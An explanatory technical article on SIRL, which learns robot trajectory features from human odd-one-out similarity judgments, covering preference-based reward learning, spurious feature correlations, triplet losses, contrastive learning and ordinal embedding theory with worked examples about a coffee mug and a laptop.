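# Learning robot reward features from human similarity judgments

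## Why a robot needs the right features before it can learn a reward

In reward learning, a robot infers what a person wants it to do from that person's feedback. It learns a reward function, which gives every possible movement a score, and then plans movements that score high. This works only if the score depends on the right features of the movement. A score for carrying a cup might depend on how close the cup comes to a keyboard or on the angle of the robot's elbow, and people's feedback will often be consistent with either. Some researchers therefore first ask people for judgments that reveal which features matter, and learn the reward afterwards. In a similarity judgment, for example, a person watches three robot movements and picks the two that are most alike.

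### A mug, a table and a laptop

*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with the example of a home robot that brings its owner a mug of coffee. On some days the owner wants the mug kept low over the table, because it is a favorite and might break if it slipped. On other days the owner wants it high above the table, because steam from a hot meal interferes with the robot's perception. A full mug should stay away from the laptop, but one holding only an espresso can pass close by, which leaves the rest of the table free. The owner's wishes change from day to day, and the robot may never sense some of the reasons for them, such as the mug being a favorite. But the wishes repeatedly involve the mug's height above the table and its distance to the laptop.

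A trajectory is a sequence of robot states over time, such as one arm movement from the counter to the table. A feature is a measurable aspect of a trajectory that a person may care about. Here there are two: the horizontal distance to the laptop, d, and the height above the table, h. The reward function R takes a trajectory and returns a number, and in the simplest case it is a weighted sum:

R = w_d × d + w_h × h

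On a full-mug day w_d is positive, and on an espresso day it is negative. The features stay the same.

The robot, however, starts with raw state rather than d and h. In the simulated arm that Bobu and colleagues used, a trajectory has 21 states of 97 numbers each, which record the positions and rotations of joints and objects. That is 2,037 numbers, but the simulated owner cares about four features. An encoder is a neural network that turns the trajectory into a short list of numbers, called its embedding. The space of embeddings is the representation, and in a good one the distance between two embeddings reflects differences that matter to the owner. A small model on top, the reward head, turns the embedding into a reward. The encoder thus serves as the features and the reward head as the weights.

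### Learning a reward from comparisons

Writing a reward function by hand is hard even for chores that anyone can describe. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the function has to work on the robot's sensor readings, and a robot can score well on a rough version without doing what its designer intended. Showing the robot what to do is not always easier. *Active preference-based learning of reward functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues) points out that people struggle to demonstrate the motion of an arm with many joints and to say how much numerical reward a movement deserves.

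Comparing is easier. A preference query shows a person two trajectories and asks which is better. To turn the answers into a reward function, most of this work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the probability of each answer to the rewards of the two trajectories:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Suppose that today the mug is full and the owner cares only about the laptop, with R = 4d and distances in meters. Trajectory A passes 0.6 m from the laptop and B passes 0.2 m from it. Their rewards are 2.4 and 0.8, so the model gives A a probability of e^2.4 / (e^2.4 + e^0.8), or about 83%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. It is 50% when the rewards are equal and approaches 100% as A's reward rises further above B's.

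To learn a reward function, the robot reverses this calculation, starting with the owner's answers and searching for the reward function that makes them most probable. Each answer adds −log P to the loss, where P is the probability that the current reward function gave to that answer. In the example, the loss is 0.18 if the owner picks A and 1.78 if the owner picks B. In the second case, training shifts the parameters so that the reward function gives B a higher probability.

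People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any answer is random. This lowers the 83% to 80% and caps the model's predicted probability for either answer at 95%. With 700 answers from a human rater, who saw clips one to two seconds long, they nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) with the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. The contractors who did most of this work took three to five seconds per answer on average. People can therefore answer preference queries quickly enough for them to be practical, but each answer provides little information, which is the harder problem.

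### When two features move together

The robot's motion planner might always lift the mug as it swings away from the laptop, so that the mug's height h is exactly half its distance d from the laptop in every training trajectory. Trajectory A is then 0.3 m above the table and B is 0.1 m. The owner still cares only about the laptop, but the reward on the training data is now (w_d + w_h/2) × d, so every pair of weights with w_d + w_h/2 = 4 predicts the same answers. More queries of the same kind would not distinguish between these pairs.

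Later the two features no longer vary together. The robot carries the mug low and far from the laptop in trajectory C (d = 0.6, h = 0.1), but high and almost directly over the laptop in trajectory D (d = 0.1, h = 0.5).

| Reward function | Probability of A over B, in training | Probability of C over D, later |
|---|---|---|
| 4d (what the owner wants) | 83% | 88% |
| 8h (height only) | 83% | 4% |
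| 2d + 4h (a mixture) | 83% | 35% |

A robot with either of the two wrong rewards would choose to carry a full mug over the keyboard. Height is spuriously correlated with the labels, which means it predicts them in the training data but is not what the person cares about.

In this example the robot was given d and h. Learning from raw state is harder for two reasons. First, many more quantities can vary along with laptop distance, such as the elbow angle and the orientation of the gripper. Second, the preference answers now shape the encoder as well as the weights, so training keeps the information that helps predict those answers and may lose the rest. For example, an encoder that reduces each trajectory to the single number 2d + 4h fits every answer above. It gives trajectory C the value 1.6, and it gives the same value to a trajectory 0.35 m up and 0.1 m from the laptop. If a later owner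 wants the mug low and far away, no reward head on top of that encoder can give these two trajectories different rewards, however many queries the owner answers.

Experiments suggest that this is a common failure. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) learned rewards for three simulated tasks from 52,326 comparisons each. A program labeled the comparisons using the true reward. In Reacher, where a two-joint arm must touch a target, the learned reward was correct on 96.6% of unseen comparisons. But a robot trained on it succeeded only 10% of the time because it folded its arm and spun, while a robot trained on the true reward succeeded 83% of the time. In a task of feeding a patient, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the training trajectories. The learned reward depended on the signed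 difference between the spoon and mouth positions instead of the distance, so it favored moving the spoon past the face and behind the head. High accuracy on comparisons that resemble the training data is therefore weak evidence that a reward is right.

A third task, scratching an itch on a person's arm, shows the importance of features most directly. More data, a larger network, perfectly consistent answers and the removal of irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a reward that taught the robot to scratch. Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues added a ready-made feature that indicated whether the robot had just made a proper scratch. The raw inputs already contained everything needed to compute this feature, but preference learning had not found it.

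The problem persists in recent work. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, simulated an arm that should pick up the larger of two cubes, and made the larger cube red in every training scene. From camera images, a standard Bradley-Terry reward ranked 83.3% of test pairs correctly. When they swapped the colors, the figure dropped to 16.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, as would happen if the reward had mostly learned to favor red. They attribute the weakness to the feedback, because one comparison carries at most one bit of information and so leaves many explanations possible. In a version without images, increasing the queries per task from 200 to 2,000 barely helped the standard methods.

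Better queries can sometimes correct a wrong reward without a separate step to learn features. A single comparison of C with D would have exposed the height-only reward. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) pursued this idea in small grid worlds in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In some of these worlds, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and calms when it stops. The agent in the training data walks to the goal and stops there, so calm water predicts success, and a learned reward may just reward the agent for standing still. Their method picks the comparisons expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward the most. It had a higher average return than ordinary preference learning on all six tasks, though the statistical support was modest. However, this approach corrects only one reward at a time, so an owner who later wants something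 else has to start over.

Even the right features leave some ambiguity. In the table above, the owner cares about height on other days, so a correct representation would include it, but the training data would still not show which of the two features mattered today. Bobu and Peng acknowledge in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* that a representation built for many tasks will contain some features that are irrelevant to a given task, and that related features can still mislead. But the representation makes the remaining problem small. With d and h, there are only two weights to find, and a few queries like C against D can determine them.

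### Where features can come from

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, reviewed more than 100 papers and set out what a good representation needs. It should capture everything relevant to the task and leave out what is irrelevant. It should take little human effort to learn, and people should be able to understand it. They turn most of this into a formula. Write φ_H for the features in the person's head and φ_R for the robot's embedding. A well-aligned representation makes the following quantity small:

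min over F of Σ ‖F φ_R − φ_H‖² + λ × (length of the embedding)

F is a linear map, and the sum runs over situations. The first term measures how well a weighted combination of the robot's numbers recovers the person's features, and λ sets the penalty for each extra number. The encoder that outputs only 2d + 4h fails on the first term. Raw state fails because it is too long and because laptop distance is not a weighted sum of coordinates. Outside a simulation, nobody can observe φ_H directly, so work with real people has to approximate it.

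The oldest way to get features is to have an engineer write them by hand. For example, the designer decides that height and distance from the laptop matter and programs both, and the robot learns only their weights. This needs little data, and people can inspect the result. But nobody can list in advance everything that every owner will care about, and a robot without a laptop feature will misread an owner who is trying to protect a laptop. Listing too many features also causes trouble, because each unnecessary one adds a chance of spurious correlation. Some methods let the user add missing features one at a time, which makes omissions less of a problem but requires more teaching.

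Self-supervised learning trains the encoder on a task built from the data itself, with no human labels. In the standard example, the autoencoder, an encoder compresses the 2,037 numbers of a trajectory into, say, six, and a second network, the decoder, reconstructs the trajectory from those six. Training reduces the difference between the original and the reconstruction, so the six numbers come to hold whatever is most useful for reconstruction. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, which replaces the fixed code with a probability distribution. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and during training the decoder receives a random value, μ + σ × noise. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows as these distributions move away from a standard bell curve. Together, the noise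 and the penalty discourage isolated codes, and trajectories with nearby codes tend to have similar raw numbers, but this may not be the similarity the owner has in mind. Moving a mug past the laptop at 5 cm or at 15 cm can make almost no difference to reconstruction, while a harmless change in the arm's posture alters dozens of numbers. Designers can choose other training tasks, such as predicting the next state, but as Bobu and Peng observe, they then have to specify tasks that bring out the features instead of specifying the features themselves.

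The remaining source is people, who can answer questions designed to teach the robot its representation. From a demonstration or a preference, the robot learns how to do the current task, but learns only indirectly what matters across tasks. Bobu and Peng propose asking people explicitly what matters across tasks, before any task comes up. SIRL, short for Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning, does this with the three-trajectory question. It assumes that two movements will seem alike to a person when the features that matter are alike, even if the arm takes quite different paths. The owner does not have to name the features or even be aware of them. Answering the questions takes effort, and in their survey, Bobu and colleagues treat it as unavoidable that better-structured representations require more work from people.

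Training an encoder on similarity judgments is worthwhile only if enough later rewards can reuse it. Suppose the encoder takes 1,000 similarity answers to train and then saves 50 preference queries on each reward learned on top of it. The queries saved match the answers used in training only at the twentieth reward. By then the owner's wishes will have changed many times, a housemate may be giving the orders, and the robot may be carrying plates or have a different arm. Whether a representation learned once can serve that many rewards is an empirical question.

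## How similarity judgments train an encoder and then a reward

SIRL first trains the encoder on people's answers to similarity queries, before anyone has said which movements are good. Later, when someone wants a task done in a certain way, it trains a reward head on that person's answers to preference queries.

### Asking which two are alike

For the simulated arm, Bobu and colleagues drew 10,000 random pairs of start and goal positions and computed the shortest path for each pair. They then bent the paths by applying a random push at up to three points on each and spreading its effect smoothly over the neighboring states. The method needs this variety because if height and laptop distance always rose together, as in the mug example, no answer could separate the two features.

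The robot draws three trajectories at random from this collection, and the person picks the two most alike. The robot stores the answer as a triplet, with the two similar trajectories as positives (P1 and P2) and the third as the negative (N).

Showing people three trajectories instead of two gives them a common standard of comparison. If they saw only two and were asked whether they are alike, the answer would depend on each person's threshold. Suppose the mug passes 30 cm from the laptop in one trajectory and 50 cm from it in another. Someone who has just watched a mug cross the keyboard may call the two alike, while someone who has been comparing wide detours may not. Their labels would then contradict each other even if they cared about exactly the same features.

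Psychologists have found a related weakness in absolute judgments. People are surprisingly bad at identifying stimuli that vary along a single dimension, considering how well they can tell the same stimuli apart. In *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, Stewart, Brown and Chater propose that people judge each stimulus by how it differs from earlier ones and don't rely on a lasting memory of absolute magnitudes. Robot trajectories vary in many ways at once, so this is only indirect evidence for asking relative questions about them.

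A second argument comes from metric learning, the branch of machine learning that fits distance functions to data. In *Learning a Distance Metric from Relative Comparisons*, Schultz and Joachims use a search engine as an example. If someone clicks on two results and skips a third, the clicked pages are probably closer to each other than to the skipped one. Labeling the skipped page "not similar" would overstate the difference, because a highly ranked page is probably still closer to the clicked ones than most pages are.

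*Semi-supervised Kernel Metric Learning Using Relative Comparisons* (Amid, Gionis and Ukkonen, 2016) uses the same odd-one-out question as SIRL to group items into clusters. Unlike a label such as "these two belong together", a relative answer doesn't require the labeler to know how fine the groups should be. The paper also lets labelers answer "don't know" and treats that as evidence that the three items are about equally far apart. SIRL's loss has no term for such an answer, so someone who sees three equally different trajectories has to pick a pair anyway, and the guess counts as much as a confident answer.

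The form of the question may matter too. Demiralp, Bernstein and Heer (2014), in *Learning Perceptual Kernels for Visualization Design*, had 600 online workers judge the similarity of shapes, colors and sizes in five formats. Workers rated pairs on a five-point or nine-point scale, or arranged the items on a plane. With triplets, they either picked the odd one out or decided which of two items was more like a given reference. The reference format gave the most consistent results, although it took more time and money than rating pairs or arranging items. SIRL asks for the odd one out, so the study is better evidence for triplets in general than for SIRL's particular question.

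The number of triplets also grows much faster than the number of trajectories. Ten trajectories form 120 triplets, but 10,000 form about 167 billion. People can judge only a tiny fraction of them, so the robot needs an encoder that also gives sensible distances for trajectories nobody has compared.

### Turning answers into distances

The encoder φ for the simulated arm is a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each. It takes the 2,037 numbers of a trajectory and returns an embedding of six. The distance between trajectories X and Y is the squared Euclidean distance between their embeddings:

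d(X, Y) = ‖φ(X) − φ(Y)‖²

In other words, the program subtracts one embedding from the other, squares the six differences and adds them up. The triplet loss then compares two such distances. It treats one trajectory, X, as the anchor, and requires the positive P to be closer to the anchor than the negative N is, by at least a margin m:

triplet(X, P, N) = max(d(X, P) − d(X, N) + m, 0)

The loss is zero if the negative is far enough away, and otherwise equals the shortfall. The margin prevents the encoder from trivially minimizing the loss by giving every trajectory the same embedding. Without the margin, that encoder would have zero loss because all the distances would be zero.

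A similarity query doesn't name an anchor. The person has said that P1 and P2 belong together, which implies both that N is farther from P1 than P2 is and that N is farther from P2 than P1 is. Using only one anchor would miss half of this. Suppose the embeddings lie on a line, with P1 at 0, P2 at 2 and N at 3, and the margin is 1. With P1 as the anchor, the loss is max(4 − 9 + 1, 0) = 0, although N is closer to P2 than P1 is. With P2 as the anchor, the loss is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4. Bobu and colleagues therefore use each positive as the anchor in turn and sum over all the stored answers:

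L_sim = Σ [triplet(P1, P2, N) + triplet(P2, P1, N)]

The encoder accepts only trajectories with 21 states. A 22nd state would add 97 numbers, and the network has no weights for them. Bobu and colleagues suggest replacing the encoder with a recurrent network, which reads states one at a time and can take any number of them. A designer could also resample every trajectory to 21 states, but the states record positions and rotations, not speeds, so a fast and a slow movement along the same path would then look identical.

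### One query, worked through

In this example, an encoder with only two outputs processes three new trajectories, A, B and C. The mug passes well clear of the laptop in A and B, but the elbow is low in A and high in B. In C, the elbow is halfway up and the mug crosses the keyboard. Before training, the encoder happens to track the elbow, so it places C between the other two, with A at (0, 0), C at (1, 0) and B at (2, 0). The owner answers that A and B are most alike. The margin is 1.

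| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of A, B and C | (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 0) | (0, 0), (0.5, 0), (2, 0) |
| d(A, B) | 4 | 0.25 |
| d(A, C) | 1 | 4 |
| d(B, C) | 1 | 2.25 |
| Term with A as anchor | 4 − 1 + 1 = 4 | 0.25 − 4 + 1 < 0, so 0 |
| Term with B as anchor | 4 − 1 + 1 = 4 | 0.25 − 2.25 + 1 < 0, so 0 |
| Loss for this query | 8 | 0 |

After training, the first coordinate separates the trajectory that crosses the keyboard from the two that avoid it, and the elbow has little effect. The owner never mentioned the laptop or the elbow. In practice, one answer would not be enough, because many other changes to the encoder would also bring the loss to zero. Training on hundreds of answers about different trajectories narrows the possibilities, because one set of weights has to fit them all.

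Some algebra shows what training does to the three points. While both terms are above zero, the loss for a query equals

1.5 × (squared distance between P1 and P2) − 2 × (squared distance from N to their midpoint) + 2m

Training therefore pulls the positives together and pushes the negative away from their midpoint. In the example, C starts exactly at the midpoint, so it is not pushed in any direction. If the three embeddings could move freely and nothing disturbed them, A and B would move toward C until all three coincided, and the loss would stall at 2. But this balance is unstable because even a slight shift of C to one side starts to drive it away, and updates from other queries normally cause such a shift. Once both loss terms reach zero, the query stops affecting training unless a later update brings the points too close again.

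### Adding a reward head

When the similarity training is over, the robot freezes the encoder and starts asking preference queries. The Bradley-Terry model and its loss are the same as before, except that the reward of a trajectory A is now R(φ(A)), the output of the head R for A's embedding. Written as a cross-entropy, with y equal to 1 if the person preferred A and 0 if the person preferred B, the loss is:

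L_pref = −Σ [y × log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − y) × log P(B preferred to A)]

Suppose the mug is full today and the head has learned to return minus the first coordinate of the embedding. The rewards of A, B and C are then 0, −0.5 and −2. The model predicts that the owner will prefer A to C with probability 1 / (1 + e^−2), or 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the owner does and 2.13 if not. The same head predicts a preference for B over C with probability 0.82, even if the owner has never compared the two, because training has placed B near A. On the original embeddings, where the first coordinate tracked the elbow, this head would have given B a reward of −2 and C a reward of −1, so it would have predicted with probability 0.73 that the owner would prefer carrying the mug over the keyboard (C) to raising the elbow (B).

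On an espresso day the owner wants the mug close to the laptop. The robot keeps the encoder and trains a new head, which might return the first coordinate with a positive sign. The new reward gives C a 0.88 probability of being preferred to A. A housemate with different wishes gets a separate head, trained on their own preference answers. Several people can split the similarity queries, and a newcomer can use the resulting encoder without having answered any, as Bobu and colleagues tested in their user study. This relies on the newcomer caring about features that the others noticed. In principle, methods that learn from demonstrations or corrections instead of preferences can also use the embedding.

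The heads in the experiments were more flexible than one with a single weight per coordinate. For the arm, Bobu and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, which has about a million weights. Such a head can learn, for instance, that a mug should stay near the laptop but not above it, which a weighted sum of distances cannot express. This flexibility also lets the head keep reducing the loss by scaling up the rewards if a person's answers are perfectly consistent. Doubling the rewards in the example raises the predicted probability from 0.88 to 0.98 without changing the order of any two trajectories. Bobu and colleagues added a penalty on large rewards to keep them from growing indefinitely.

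When the encoder is frozen, the preference loss changes only the head, so the answers to a few dozen questions about full mugs can't erase what the encoder has learned about height. But no head can recover a feature that the encoder failed to capture. In the simulations, SIRL did better with a frozen encoder, while all the encoders trained in other ways did better when preference answers could still adjust them.

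### Where the triplet loss comes from

Researchers in metric learning developed most of these parts before anyone applied them to robots. Schultz and Joachims started from statements of the form "A is closer to B than A is to C". They required the squared distance from A to C to exceed the squared distance from A to B by at least 1, and penalized any shortfall. They used this method to learn how heavily to weight each word when comparing web pages from seven universities. When pages from the same university were labeled as closer, the learned distance agreed with 98.4% of comparisons among unseen pages, against 80.7% for the best fixed distance. When pages on the same topic were labeled as closer, such as student or course pages, the learned distance agreed with 75.4% and the best fixed distance with 61.8%. The pages were the same in both cases, so the comparisons determined which words mattered.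 SIRL depends on the same effect, but in the web-page experiment a program generated the comparisons from known categories, and performance leveled off only after about 150,000 of them.

Weinberger and Saul (2009), in *Distance Metric Learning for Large Margin Nearest Neighbor Classification*, put the idea in the form that later work adopted. Their method classifies an item by the labels of its nearest neighbors. One part of the loss pulls an item toward selected neighbors with the same label, and another pushes away any item with a different label that isn't at least a margin of 1 farther away than those neighbors. They showed that the size of the margin is arbitrary in their setting, because changing it only rescales the distances in the solution. SIRL's encoder can also stretch its embeddings freely, so its margin probably matters little beyond setting their scale. SIRL has no separate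 pulling term, so its loss stops pulling positives together once the negative is far enough away.

Both of these methods learned fairly simple transformations of features they were given. Hoffer and Ailon (2014), in *Deep metric learning using Triplet network*, trained a deep network on comparisons of distances and found that it learned better representations than a Siamese network, which learns from pairs labeled similar or dissimilar. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a deep network on such comparisons for faces, using 100 to 200 million images of about 8 million people. Each comparison used two photographs of one person, the anchor and the positive, and a photograph of someone else, the negative.

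Schroff and colleagues found that the choice of triplets strongly affected training. Most random triplets already satisfied the margin, so the network learned nothing from them. But choosing the hardest negatives early on could make the network collapse and give every face the same embedding. They used negatives that were farther from the anchor than the positive, but by less than the margin. They could search for these in batches of about 1,800 images because they already knew who was in each photograph. This is harder in SIRL, because a person has to answer each query before it's clear which trajectory is the negative. Its random queries may therefore waste some human effort on triplets the encoder already gets right. Bobu and colleagues suggest choosing more informative queries as future work.

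For its triplet loss, SIRL cites *Learning local feature descriptors with triplets and shallow convolutional neural networks* by Balntas, Riba and colleagues (2016), which is about matching small patches of photographs. They pointed out that earlier methods used only two of the three distances in a triplet and ignored the one between the positive and the negative. They therefore checked which of the two similar patches was closer to the negative and made that one the anchor. This swap keeps only the larger of the two terms in SIRL's loss, whereas SIRL adds both and so treats the two similar items equally from the start. The swap was an optional refinement for patches, and it reduced the average rate of false matches only slightly, from 6.8% to 6.5%.

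Bobu and colleagues note that earlier work used triplet losses to model how people perceive objects. To their knowledge, SIRL was the first to use one to model how people perceive trajectories independently of any task. Later methods for camera images kept the loss but ranked the triplets by preference.

### When a designer decides what is alike

Triplet losses belong to a larger family called contrastive learning, which brings the embeddings of similar items together and moves those of different items apart. In its best-known form, no person judges similarity. SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, takes an image and makes two altered copies by random cropping, color distortion and blurring. The two copies count as alike, and copies of all other images in the batch count as different.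 For copies i and j of the same image, the loss is

−log [e^(s(i, j)/τ) / Σ e^(s(i, k)/τ)]

Here s is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between close and distant ones. The sum runs over every copy k in the batch except i. The fraction works like the Bradley-Terry probability, but with thousands of options instead of two, and training makes the true partner the most probable choice. In a batch of 8,192 images, each pair of copies has 16,382 negatives. A program can generate these with very little compute, whereas SIRL gets one negative from each human answer.

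The designer's list of alterations thus defines similarity. Chen and colleagues tested how much the list matters by training encoders with different strengths of color distortion, then freezing each encoder and fitting a linear classifier on top. Accuracy on the ImageNet photographs rose from 59.6% to 63.2% as the distortion increased from one-eighth to full strength. The same change slightly lowered accuracy in ordinary training on human labels. They argue that two crops of one photograph usually have similar colors, so a network can match them by color without learning about the objects in them. This is a spurious correlation like the red cube in the earlier example, and the designers removed it because they knew color was a poor guide.

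A designer might alter a robot's trajectories by moving its elbow while leaving the mug's path unchanged. An encoder trained to treat these trajectories as similar would learn to ignore the elbow, which suits most owners but not someone with a shelf of glasses next to the arm. Bobu and colleagues object that this kind of similarity comes from a designer's rules and may not match what users consider similar. If the designer leaves out an alteration, the encoder may also keep details that nobody cares about, which can interfere with training the reward head.

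They nevertheless see the approaches as complementary. Self-supervised learning could remove many irrelevant details without human labels, and similarity answers could then adjust what is left. SIRL includes an optional step of this kind, with a variational autoencoder in place of image alterations. The encoder first trains on reconstruction, then continues from those weights with the similarity loss. In simulation, this step sometimes helped in a small grid world but hurt with the robot arm, whose inputs had 2,037 numbers, because reconstruction alone had produced a poor starting point.

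## What similarity judgments can and cannot reveal in principle

SIRL depends on Bobu and colleagues' premise that two behaviors are alike to a person if and only if the features that matter are alike. This premise determines when two trajectories match. But the three trajectories in a similarity query usually all differ in features that matter, and the premise doesn't determine which difference the person will judge smallest.

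### When a robot's features match a person's

In their survey of robot representations, Bobu and colleagues point out that a person and a robot never observe quite the same thing. For example, the person sees a favorite mug, while the robot receives joint angles and object positions. Alignment can only mean that the two interpret their observations in a similar way. The survey therefore scores an embedding by its length and by the error in recovering the person's features φ_H from it with a linear map F.

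The restriction to linear maps reflects the survey's criterion of low human effort. A complicated map could recover laptop distance even from raw state, but fitting it might take a great many labeled examples. Once the robot has F, it can show its owner a trajectory with its estimate of each feature, so meeting another criterion, that people should be able to understand the representation, takes little extra work. The length penalty is crude because it depends only on how many numbers the representation contains. SIRL's encoder for the arm has two more outputs than its simulated owner has features, so it could retain irrelevant detail. Later work on CLEA, a method that learns from what users try out and ignore, measured versions of these criteria.

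When there are several tasks, φ_H stands for whatever matters across all of them. For several people, Bobu and colleagues suggest aligning the robot to everyone's combined features, to each person's features separately, or to the combined features first and then to each person's.

*What Matters to You?* (2023), the paper behind the camera-image method RAPL, uses a different definition, which compares the robot's answers with the person's on triplet questions of the form "is x closer to y than to z?" The two definitions can disagree because the linear one measures only whether the information is present, while the triplet one also measures whether it has the right weight. Suppose the embedding is (100d, h), where d is the distance to the laptop and h is the height above the table. A linear map recovers both features exactly, so the recovery error is zero. But height hardly affects the distances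 in this embedding, so the robot would answer many triplet questions differently from an owner who weighs both features equally.

### Why the right embedding serves every reward

Suppose similarity training works perfectly and the embedding equals the person's features f up to a rotation Q and a shift b, so that φ = Qf + b. The following derivation is elementary algebra and does not come from the SIRL paper. A linear reward on the features has the form R = w · f. Undoing the shift and the rotation gives f = Qᵀ(φ − b), and therefore

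R = (Qw) · φ − (Qw) · b

The last term is the same for every trajectory, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. Every linear reward on the person's features is therefore equivalent to a linear reward on the embedding, with weights Qw.

In the mug example, the owner's full-mug reward was 4d. Trajectory A (d = 0.6, h = 0.3) had a reward of 2.4 and trajectory B (d = 0.2, h = 0.1) had a reward of 0.8. If the encoder returns the rotated coordinates 0.6d − 0.8h and 0.8d + 0.6h, it places A at (0.12, 0.66) and B at (0.04, 0.22). A head with weights 2.4 and 3.2 then gives A and B the same rewards as before, so the model still predicts an 83% probability that the owner prefers A. On an espresso day, both weights change sign. Neither coordinate is the distance to the laptop, but the head still has only two weights to learn.

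The same argument works for any invertible linear map, including one that stretches some features more than others. It also holds approximately when the recovered features have small errors. If they are off by at most ε for every trajectory, each reward is off by at most ε times the length of w. With a weight of 4 and errors of up to 5 cm, the difference between A's and B's rewards could be from 1.2 to 2.0 instead of 1.6, and the predicted probability would be between 77% and 88%.

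No head can restore a feature that the encoder has collapsed, as with the earlier encoder that kept only 2d + 4h. The model gives two trajectories with the same embedding a 50% chance each of being preferred, whatever the owner wants. The encoder may also keep a feature, but at a hundredth of its proper scale. A head can compensate with a weight a hundred times larger, but this also multiplies any error in that part of the embedding by a hundred.

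### What the answers leave open

Ordinal embedding, the branch of mathematics that reconstructs points from comparisons of their distances, addresses whether triplet answers can produce such an embedding. *Some theory for ordinal embedding* (2015) considers points that densely fill a connected region. It proves that any map into a space of the same dimension that preserves the answers to "is x closer to y than to z?" must be a similarity transformation (a combination of rotation, reflection, shift and uniform scaling). *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) restates the result for growing samples, provided that some arrangement of points satisfies all the answers. If an owner's judgments follow ordinary distance between features, complete and consistent answers would therefore give the embedding that transfer requires.

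Real datasets contain only a small fraction of the possible similarity comparisons. *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms* (2019) puts the threshold for n points in d dimensions at about n × d × log n comparisons. With fewer, many different arrangements of the points fit the answers. For 10,000 trajectories and four features, the threshold is roughly 370,000 comparisons. SIRL's simulated judges answered at most 1,000 queries, which gave at most 2,000 comparisons. However, the threshold applies to methods that can place each point freely, and SIRL has to fit all its trajectories with one network. This constraint can reduce the number of comparisons needed if the network generalizes well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

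When the data has a gap, even a complete set of similarity answers may not determine how wide the gap is. *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding* (2019) describes points on a line, half between −0.1 and 0.1 and half between 0.9 and 1.1, that could be arranged very differently and still give the same answers. For instance, moving the second group out to around 10 changes no answer, because every point stays closer to its own group and the order within each group is unchanged. A robot might collect similar data if it always passed either very close to the laptop or far from it. An encoder could then exaggerate the gap, and a reward that was linear in distance from the laptop would no longer be linear on the embedding. A flexible head could correct this, but only with preference answers that compare trajectories across the gap.

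However good the data are, similarity judgments cannot reveal whether a person prefers more or less of a feature. This follows from a short argument that goes beyond the cited theorems. Reversing the sign of every feature changes no distance, so an owner who wants the mug near the laptop and one who wants it far away can give identical similarity answers. One encoder can therefore serve both owners, but no number of similarity answers can replace a preference query.

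Similarity judgments don't determine the orientation of the axes either. A head can work with rotated features, but a person who inspects a single coordinate may find that it mixes height and laptop distance. To explain itself as the survey proposes, the robot needs the map F, and estimating F requires examples labeled with actual feature values.

Finally, suppose the robot holds the mug upright in every trajectory it shows. The mug's tilt then contributes nothing to the distance between any two trajectories, so an encoder can ignore tilt or respond strongly to it without changing any answer. How it treats the first tilted mug depends on arbitrary details of training. Similarity judgments also cannot separate features that always vary together, like height and laptop distance in the earlier example.

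### How much one answer can carry

A preference query has two possible answers, so an answer carries at most 1 bit. A similarity query has three, so the limit is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues, 2022) counts a question of the form "is x closer to y than to z?" as at most one bit, and notes that three items allow three such questions. Picking the most similar pair answers two of them, but carries less than 2 bits because their answers are not independent. Three distances can be ordered in six ways, so specifying the full order takes about 2.58 bits. The person's answer identifies the shortest distance but not which of the other two is longer, which would take 1 more bit.

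An answer reaches the limit only if all three options were equally likely beforehand and the person makes no mistakes. If the encoder already assigns 90% probability to one option and 5% to each of the others, an error-free answer supplies only 0.57 bits on average. Random queries therefore become less informative as the encoder improves.

Human inconsistency reduces the information in an answer even more. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) uses a dataset of 4.7 million odd-one-out answers about photographs of 1,854 objects. For 1,000 of the triplets, 30 people each gave an answer, and a person agreed with the most common answer among the others only 67.8% of the time. If the majority is right and the errors split evenly between the other two options, one answer carries about 0.36 bits. To match an error-free preference answer, a similarity answer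 would have to be right about 90% of the time. Both figures are calculated here, not reported in the paper. People may agree more about robot movements with two or three obvious features than about photographs of unrelated objects, and disagreement between people doesn't mean that each person is inconsistent. Still, the extra half bit is a weak argument for similarity queries.

A better argument is that a similarity answer stays useful when the reward changes, while part of a preference answer concerns only today's weights.

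### When two features compete

The gap in SIRL's premise shows up in the smallest possible example. Let the features be laptop distance and height in suitable units, and take the trajectories A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 1). Suppose the owner's sense of difference is

a × (difference in laptop distance)² + b × (difference in height)²

The difference is a between A and B, b between A and C, and a + b between B and C. An owner who weighs height more (a < b) picks A and B as most alike, while one who weighs the laptop more picks A and C. The answer reveals how strongly the owner cares about each feature, which is part of a preference, but not whether the owner wants the mug high or low. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that similarity queries may become as hard to judge as preference queries when several important features change at once. Some participants in their user study reported trouble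 trading off the features.

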